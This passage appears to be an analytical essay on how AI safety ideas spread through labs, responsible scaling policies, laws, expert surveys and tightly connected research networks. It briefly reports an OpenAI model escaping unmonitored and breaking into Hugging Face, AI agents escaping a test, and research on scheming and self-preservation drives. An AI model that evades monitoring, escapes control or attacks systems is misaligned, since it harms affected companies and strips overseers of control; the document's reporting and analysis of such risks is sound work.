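Many of the companies' safety staff had worked on AI safety before they joined. Evan Hubinger came to Anthropic from Yudkowsky's institute. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. Anca Dragan had written a paper with Stuart Russell on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. She left a professorship at Berkeley to lead safety work at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, her colleague at DeepMind, earned his doctorate at Berkeley.

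Such people sometimes object in public, though it is easier to criticize a rival than one's own employer. In September 2026 Shah and Dragan wrote that GPT-6 Astra, a new model from their employer's rival OpenAI, showed a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, they warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to improve transparency, and thought that regulation could help.

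Amodei says hiring can spread safety practices between companies. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. If he is right, executives at those companies could take up a practice because they believe they are losing good engineers, even if they do not believe that AI is dangerous. However, his evidence is his own recollection, and his example is an unnamed "practice X".

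Hiring safety researchers does not guarantee that a company will listen to them. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Google was moving 90 people who assess the risks of its Gemini models out of DeepMind and into the unit that deals with public policy and governments. The move takes them further from the people who train the models, though it may give them more contact with lawmakers.

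### A proposal from outside the companies

One important idea came largely from outside the developers. In 2023 ARC Evals, a small team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was urging developers to adopt what it called responsible scaling policies, which tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities that developers measure. The team was part of a non-profit that Christiano had founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and it later became an independent organisation called METR.

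METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy with five parts. A developer names the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, lists the protections it would need, tests for early signs of danger, says what it will do if the protections are not ready, and lets outsiders check that it keeps its commitments.

For example, tests might show that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent all users, including its own staff, from getting this help, and protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft. If it could not prevent misuse, it would withhold the model, even from its own employees. If it could not protect the weights, it would stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved.

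ARC Evals hoped that this conditional form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because each group could expect the tests to support its view. It described the policies as a first step that companies could take by themselves. In October 2023, it revised the text to say that it was not offering the policies as a replacement for regulation, because some readers had worried that it was.

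METR credits Christiano with much of the "intellectual content and design", and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for most of the Horizon fellows in Washington. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation of the idea. ARC Evals had already been consulting several parties. Its explanation cites a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, both of which discuss responsible scaling. The proposal therefore seems to have spread through private conversations before most people could read it.

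Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader idea. Anthropic added a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Its models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree, and level 4 was to be defined later. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

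Christiano, the proposal's main designer, was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped to oversee the company. The board had to consult the trust before changing the policy. Anthropic was the first company to adopt the proposal. Christiano's role meets the trust condition for a two-step flow very well, but it makes Anthropic's adoption poor evidence that anybody independent had examined the idea.

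### From one company to twelve

OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led the team behind it. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework, which Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe announced. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy encouraged both companies and that they acted "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight.

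Anthropic may be right about its influence, but the three companies also shared other influences, as the Illinois doctors did. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy, staff from all three companies co-wrote a paper that proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and using the results to decide how to train and release them. Dafoe and Christiano were co-authors. That autumn the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including those on "responsible capability scaling", before the Bletchley Park summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might well have written frameworks even if Anthropic had not gone first.

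Governments then made the practice an international expectation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They promised to publish the frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta published its framework a week earlier, on 3 February.

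Meta adopted a framework even though Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at less than 1%. A company could evidently adopt a framework without its most senior scientist accepting the argument behind it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 companies had followed Anthropic in adopting one by early 2026.

### Into law, with the pause mostly removed

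Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company can sign the code to show it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should write a framework, decide how much risk is acceptable, and proceed only if a model stays within that limit.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote California's SB 53 after the governor vetoed his stricter bill in 2024. He drew on a report from experts the governor had convened, led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others who were not known as campaigners on loss of control. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers choose the thresholds themselves and can revise the framework if they publish their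 reasons.

Anthropic, Williams and Freund all say that the companies' frameworks informed the EU code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic benefits from this account, but the laws make it plausible. Legislators could hardly have told companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" before some company had shown what one looked like.

The documents that led from ARC Evals to law differed widely on what a developer should do if its safeguards are not ready.

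| Date | Document | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Pause training, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| September 2023 | ARC Evals' proposal | Pause, or continue because of reckless rivals and admit openly that this is unsafe |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | Do not release a model that is still at "high" risk, or further develop one still at "critical" |
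| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | Put work on hold or take extra precautions |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Do not develop or release the model |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Proceed only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Follow the developer's own framework |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's third version | No general promise to pause |

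Anthropic widened the exceptions to its promise before dropping the promise altogether. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its policy allowed weaker safeguards only in extreme cases, such as when "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, required only that a rival be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls this sort of clause a relaxation of commitments. ARC Evals had also proposed an exception, but a developer that used it would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

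The third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic had previously committed to protecting against theft by hostile states, but the new version instead recommends this protection for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters it activated in May 2025 to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to report regularly on the overall risk from its models. Because it has signed the EU code, Anthropic still accepts a condition that it removed from its own policy, although it decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

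Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low but did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and a company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. Anthropic pointed to a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It also cited "heightened competition" when it explained the change to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

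Karnofsky had helped ARC Evals present the original idea. About two and a half years later, as an Anthropic employee, he led the work on this version, which removed the idea's central promise. In the comments on his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had always written about such commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. If people did join Anthropic because they expected it to pause, the company had recruited them with a stronger promise than its policy contained.

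Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were less critical. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering the extra reports.

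### What the frameworks did in 2026

OpenAI's Astra was a serious test of whether the frameworks could slow a model down. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing work on the model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached this threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level, and the company said it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had released Astra by mid-September, so the framework delayed the model and probably made it safer, but did not stop its release.

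The same framework had not prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was running the new monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a weakness in the whole approach, because safeguards that depend on measured capabilities will come too late if the developer underestimates those capabilities.

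OpenAI responded by rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It also paused its largest training run and made the monitoring compulsory for its most capable models, which took about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing certain frontier training runs. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would begin examining its models and safeguards on site. METR had earlier proposed, from outside, the frameworks that OpenAI and other companies adopted.

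Google also changed its framework. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes new levels below the company's red lines, meant to catch a model before it reaches those lines. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Google's safety report from the following month, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), includes a section on independent external testing.

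Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. The company also replaced some firm promises with public goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals almost three months early by building an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. Anthropic chose the length of this delay itself. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

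### Conviction or self-interest?

Companies might adopt safety policies mainly because the policies suit their products, improve their reputations or protect them in court, rather than because anyone fears AI.

Mengesha argues that companies will spend too little on making AI safer for society, because the developer pays the cost and may fall behind, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Mengesha also expects companies to resist rules that specify in advance exactly when they must act, because managers want to keep their options open.

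The history of the frameworks fits this quite well. Testing and publishing, which a company can do without giving up a product, lasted and became part of the law, while the promise to stop mostly weakened. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or make its products less available. Meta published its framework a week before a deadline. Since January 2026, Californian law has required large developers to publish a framework, whatever they believe.

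Critics suspect more ambitious motives. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the two companies stand to gain from their warnings. 凤凰网 quotes one internet user who thought Anthropic wanted a protected position like a licensed bank's and OpenAI wanted a freeze before it ran out of money. This is speculation, but a rule that slowed every developer would help any company that had already decided to slow down.

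Self-interest explains the early history less well. In September 2023 no law required a safety framework, and Anthropic had no rival's framework to match. A company that only wanted a better reputation could have chosen a subject its customers cared about more, such as bias or privacy. It would also have had little reason to write down conditions for stopping its own research. The founders were also worried about AI safety years before they had products.

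The evidence from 2026 is more ambiguous. Using a fifth more computing for monitoring and accepting a six-week delay in a close race would be a lot to do for appearances. But OpenAI's agent had just broken into another company, so OpenAI's lawyers and investors had their own reasons to want better monitoring. We can't use OpenAI's caution after the attack to tell the two explanations apart.

Each explanation probably accounts for a different stage. People who believed the argument wrote the first frameworks, which is why these dealt with biological weapons and AI systems that act on their own. Government pressure and the example of competitors better explain why nine more companies joined the first three. Commercial interest and the absence of the regulation the designers had hoped for probably explain which promises lasted.

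### What other AI researchers believe

Founders and safety teams are a small part of the field. If their views had spread widely among AI researchers, most researchers should at least know the basic arguments.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth were from industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

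In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements. Someone can think researchers should be concerned about disaster without thinking it is likely. Only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

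Field also asked about four ideas from the safety literature. The best test is probably instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. This idea underlies Hinton's example of an AI that takes control because control is useful for almost any task.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
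| Scalable oversight, or supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition, or giving AI the aims we would have if we were wiser | 77% |
| Markov random fields, a technical topic in machine learning | 41% |

Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that 21% had heard of it.) The last row shows that many of them were also unfamiliar with a standard topic in their own field. However, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, so some had evidently reached that conclusion without knowing the term, perhaps from a colleague, a film or their own reasoning. The survey is therefore a better measure of how far AI safety's vocabulary has spread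 than of how far its ideas have.

People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more about AI. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample account for part of the pattern. The correlations are also small. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, for example, explains only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents think people overstate the risks.

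Field's reading experiment was a better test of persuasion. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts: a piece by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid essay about the near future, or a *Wired* article that did not mention human-level AI or extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

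Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Field found that their views shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. The *Wired* article had much the same effect as the warnings.

Reading about the danger may still have an effect that this study was too small to detect. Only 87 people continued past the texts, or about 22 for each. With groups that small, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Asking people before and after makes the test more sensitive, but not nearly enough to find an effect as small as the progressive creators' 0.1 standard deviations. The texts also differed in author and argument, so even a clear result would not have shown whether Russell's reputation or his reasoning was responsible.

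In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers. By Field's account, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. The survey also included Russell's short summary of why advanced AI might be dangerous, and more than half of those asked said it described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. So the concern is common well beyond safety teams. But both surveys came before AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a company, and researchers may think differently now.

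Neither survey asked worried respondents who had convinced them. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022 and found that they preferred material written by other machine-learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. A colleague who works on oversight may be more persuasive to them than Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and would be much closer to what Katz meant by an opinion leader.

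## What changes when a field has few insiders?

AI researchers may prefer to hear about risk from a colleague, but few of their colleagues specialise in it. A count in September 2025 put the staff of AI safety organisations worldwide at the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and about 500 full-time workers in governance, policy and advocacy. The person who made the count had estimated a total of about 400 three years earlier.

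The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. One reader, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. Another, at a Cambridge institute, said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the subject. The count also leaves out people who work on safety at organisations with other purposes. The figure of 500 for governance is therefore rough, and it includes officials as well as campaigners. The European Union's AI Office is the largest employer on the list, with 50 people, and seven of the 45 organisations employ about two-fifths of the total.

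Even fewer people talk to politicians full-time. In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, which held 406 meetings with congressional staff, estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The director was arguing that donors should pay for more advocacy, after most of them had turned the group down, and did not publish the list of names. But different choices about whom to count would not change the ratio much. Including the Center's own staff of ten, whom the estimate left out, as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Counting the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a forecasting group, as researchers would raise it to about 4.

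By the director's figures, the country has one advocate for every ten members of Congress, and the same advocates would also have to cover federal agencies and state legislatures. Researchers therefore often have to present their own ideas to lawmakers, who then don't get the second opinion that an intermediary would give.

A small field can be right. How much others should rely on its members depends on how those members came to agree, who listens to whom, and how many people connect the field to the outside world.

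### A hundred voices that count as two

When two doctors agree that a patient is anaemic, the second opinion adds a lot if each doctor ordered a separate blood test. It adds much less if they both read the same laboratory report, because a mix-up at the laboratory would have misled them both.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation between people's errors, r. It is 0 when one person's mistake says nothing about another's, and 1 when they all make the same mistake. If n people are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, their average opinion is as reliable as the average of this many independent opinions:

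effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely estimates scatter around the truth. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Correlated estimates share some mistakes, which don't cancel, so averaging them divides the variance only by the effective number.

| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
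|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

A hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent people, while ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five. Adding people to the larger group would hardly help, because a group with correlation r is never worth more than 1 ÷ r independent people, which is 2 in this case.

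Mark Beall told a House committee that Nobel laureates "speak in unison" about superintelligence, presenting their agreement as a reason to believe them. Their agreement is stronger evidence if each laureate studied the question separately than if most of them were convinced by the same few writers, because a mistake by those writers could have misled everyone they convinced. The same applies to the hundreds of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement.

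Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, since accurate thermometers also agree with each other. Nobody has measured r for people who work on AI safety, and measuring it would be hard because their most important forecasts can't be checked yet. The correlation probably also varies with the question. Two researchers who ran separate experiments on whether a model can write malicious code may make quite different mistakes, even if they took their view of superintelligence from the same book.

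Politicians can more easily see whether experts agree than why they agree. In Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities, agreement is part of what gives experts influence over governments. Experts who all learned from each other may therefore have as much influence as experts who reached the same view separately, even though agreement within the first group is weaker evidence that the view is right.

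### When people average what they hear

People talk to each other and adjust their opinions, but the effective-number formula is based on opinions that are formed once and then reported. In a simple model of this adjustment, which economists mostly credit to the statistician Morris DeGroot, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to. The weights are fixed and show how much each person trusts the others.

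Suppose an insider in AI safety puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and two outsiders each put it at 5%. The insider gives a weight of 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.1 to each outsider's. Each outsider gives a weight of 0.5 to both their own opinion and the insider's, and the outsiders don't talk to each other.

| Round | Insider | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 41% | 27.5% |
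| 2 | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 36.3% |
| Eventually | 37.1% | 37.1% |

A plain average of the three starting opinions would be 20%, but the group settles on 37% because the insider's opinion gets about 71% of the weight.

That share can be worked out without going through the rounds. A person's influence is the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to them, with each listener's influence multiplied by the weight that listener gives them:

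insider's share = 0.8 × insider's share + 0.5 × outsiders' combined share

So the outsiders' combined share is 0.4 times the insider's. Since the shares add up to 1, the insider's share is 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%, and each outsider's is about 14%. If all three started with independent opinions of equal quality, the view they end up sharing would be about as reliable as the average of 1.8 independent opinions.

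The insider's influence would be just as large if the insider were too relaxed. With the starting opinions reversed, the group would settle on about 18%, well below the plain average of 35%. If the insider listened more, giving half the weight to the two outsiders, the insider's share of the influence would fall from 71% to 50%.

The insider also treats the outsiders' opinions as new information when they partly repeat the insider's own. After the first round, both outsiders say 27.5%, but half of each outsider's new opinion came from the insider. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) describes people in this model as failing to adjust for information that they hear more than once. It cites experiments with three-person networks in which participants learned fairly well in some circumstances, but were worse at handling repeated observations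 and indirect information of uncertain origin, which make up much of what a lawmaker hears about superintelligence.

The weights in the example are invented, but attention does seem to be unequal. Most of the British parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed knew little about AI, so they had little reason to give their own first impressions much weight. On the attention insiders give outsiders, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recalls a 2023 post by David Krueger, the AI professor who later joined Bernie Sanders's panel. Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. One was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

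### Can a crowd correct its best-known members?

Golub and Jackson studied when one person's mistake hardly matters in a large crowd. They assumed that everyone begins with an independent estimate that is right on average but may be too high or too low. They proved that the society converges on the truth as it grows if, and only if, the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

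If attention is mutual and everyone gives equal weight to everyone they listen to, including themselves, a person's influence on the group's final view is the number of people they listen to divided by the sum of those numbers for the whole group. In a ring where each person listens to themselves and their two neighbours, everyone has an influence of 1% if there are 100 people and 0.01% if there are 10,000. If instead everyone listens only to themselves and one central person, who listens to everyone, the central person's influence is about 34% in a group of 100 and about 33% in a group of 10,000. About a third of any mistake by that person therefore stays in the final view, no matter how many people join.

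A small group can have the same effect as a single person. Golub and Jackson showed that a society fails to learn if a group of limited size keeps getting some minimum share of everyone's attention, even if most people hear from it only indirectly. They also found that how fast people reach a consensus has nothing to do with whether it is correct, so a scientific consensus deserves no extra trust for forming quickly.

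Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, found a similar danger in a different model, where people learn by trying things and watching how they turn out for others. In an example in the working paper, *Learning from Neighbors*, everyone chooses between a familiar option and a new one, which is better. People stand in an endless line, and each sees the results of their two neighbours and of a small "royal family". Everyone favours the new option at first, so an unlimited number of people try it. The society may still end up with the worse option, because everyone sees the royal family's results, and a run of bad ones can put them all off the new option.

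*Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) showed that this can happen even when everybody reasons carefully. In its example, members of the public see what the royals choose and then ignore their own evidence, which is sensible for each of them because several royals' choices are a better guide than one person's evidence. As a result, the public's evidence never gets used. Suppose there are three royals and each has a 30% chance of being misled. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 2.7% of the time, whether the society has a thousand members or a million. If they all relied on the same evidence, the chance would be close to 30%.

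People in a laboratory experiment behaved roughly as the averaging model predicts. In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave each participant a private clue and asked for a guess, then let participants see their neighbours' guesses and guess again, several times. They compared a random network, a network of separate groups, and a network with a royal family. The royal-family network was the most likely to sustain an incorrect consensus, while separate groups were more likely to keep disagreeing.

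Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are perhaps the most prestigious figures in AI safety. Don Beyer, Debbie Wasserman Schultz and Sanders have all cited Hinton or experts like him, and ControlAI's briefings began with a list that included both men. If another hundred lawmakers became worried because they trust the same experts, that would matter a great deal politically, but it would not be new evidence about the danger.

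The models leave out that people can change whom they trust, and that a lawmaker who notices five visitors citing the same scientist can count them as one source. Most lawmakers also have no independent evidence about AI for Hinton's views to outweigh, so deferring to the best-informed person available is probably wiser than averaging a hundred uninformed guesses. The models' results apply better to AI researchers, who have their own evidence and might stop using it if they deferred to a famous colleague.

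*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from each other, reports that societies learn better when everyone plays a similar role. It also reports that a group many people watch, called a "royal family", does harm when it doesn't watch them back. Hinton cannot become less famous, but he and other prominent researchers could reduce this harm by paying more attention to people who know things they don't.

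### Connections that depend on a few people

A small field may also have few people who link it to other groups. Suppose ten safety researchers and ten ethics researchers are connected only through one person, who has worked with both groups. That person is a broker, someone who provides most of the links between two groups. If the broker changes jobs, all 100 possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher lose their connection.

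If each broker has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, adding a second broker lowers the chance of losing the whole connection that year from 20% to 4%. This assumes that the brokers leave for unrelated reasons. If the same foundation pays both and stops, the second broker gives much less protection.

The best data on brokers come from research papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the divide between AI safety, which they associate with advanced systems and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the selected papers, linking any two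 who had co-written one.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category, which is strong homophily. They then traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. They concluded that exchange between the fields depended critically on a few people.

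Nearly all of the concentration in the 58% figure is unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was but randomly shuffled the labels for safety and ethics researchers, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths. A few people have a great many co-authors, and they sit on most of the short paths between any two groups in the network. When the researchers kept everyone's number of co-authors but rearranged the links at random, the figure fell to 38.3%, so the real pattern of collaboration also concentrates paths in a few people.

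Roytburg and Miller also stressed how easily the connections break. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths that ran through the top 1% fell to zero. The same happened in both randomised networks, so the result isn't specific to safety and ethics. Their evidence on distance is better. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The two fields seem further apart than expected by chance, though not drastically.

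About half of the authors in the network were classed as mixed because their papers used terms from both fields. A few keywords were enough for that label, so it doesn't prove that they worked seriously on both subjects, but the overlap does make it less likely that the fields are two completely separate groups.

The study measures who wrote papers together, not who reads or cites whom. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work, and it doesn't measure influence on policy or companies. A safety researcher and an ethicist who have never written a paper together may still advise the same minister. Some separation could even be useful if it preserves different opinions, as it did in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. A minister who hears from both might learn more than if the two fields had already settled their differences in private.

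No one has mapped the links between AI safety researchers and governments in this way, but some of them clearly depend on one or two people. A single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in Canada. In France, the head of an AI safety think tank guessed in 2026 that perhaps five people were meeting policymakers and journalists about the subject. The same person complained that colleagues often called an institution "already covered" when one person had given one talk there in 2023. The think tank head also asked funders to stop refusing grants because groups overlap. The example of the two brokers supports this request, as long as the overlapping groups don't all depend on the same funder.

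### Shared forums, funders and training

A 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff and colleagues gives the fullest description of the background that people who work on AI safety share, which bears on how independent they are. The study treats AI safety as an epistemic community and examines four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

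The study begins with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. What she learns leads her to take a job at an AI company, and in her spare time she reads research that other members post on the same forums. The community has shaped her beliefs, her choice of career and her idea of good evidence. Other students with the same background have gone into universities and government.

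If this is typical, it matters for anyone who tries to check a claim by asking around. A senator might hear the same warning from a company engineer, a professor and a think-tank analyst. They have different employers and apparently different interests, so the senator could reasonably count them as three sources. But if all three learned the argument from the same books and forums, r could be high and the senator may have little more than one independent source. Ahmed's team argued that members' spread through industry, academia and policy organisations ensures that their ideas continue to influence the debate.

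The team also described how money had connected the community. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the organisations, researchers and media projects that spread these ideas. It closed within a year when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The community survived, which suggests it depended less on any one donor than a simple picture of brokers would imply. But the collapse shows that one event can hit many supposedly separate groups at once.

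The study describes a culture, so it can't show how similar the members' errors are. The researchers chose not to examine rival communities in depth, and we don't know whether AI ethics or economics would look much less inbred. The study also appeared in a critical setting, a special issue of the journal *First Monday* introduced by *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). The issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what can be said in mainstream computer science publications.

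Transformer's account of the field's insularity is in some ways more telling, because the outlet's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation critics complain about most often. By Transformer's count, the foundation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It and a few like-minded donors also pay for most of the programmes that train new safety researchers. Politico had found that the same foundation funded many of the AI fellows in Washington.

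METR, the group that proposed responsible scaling policies, shows how closely connected the field is. It tests the models of companies where its founder and several of its researchers used to work, and it has hired people from the foundations and career services that support the field. Paul Christiano, who founded METR's parent organisation, went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving.

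None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. But good faith doesn't make people's errors independent. Friends who are honest with each other can still share a blind spot, and they may find it harder to notice because everyone they trust has it too.

### Repetition or confirmation?

Critics think this has already misled the field. Transformer warned of an intellectual bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". It quoted a 2025 paper about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers would not approve of. The paper compared research on scheming to attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when researchers eager to find language read too much into the animals' behavior. It pointed out that most claims about scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors,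 in a close community that already believed superintelligence might be near. When the same few people write many papers, those papers may provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Some critics see the same problem in how the field chooses its subjects. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings, attracted a rush of students and money. Dan Hendrycks called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He is himself an insider, as director of the Center for AI Safety, one of the field's best-known organisations. Language technology researchers complained that newcomers ignored their conferences and then rediscovered known methods.

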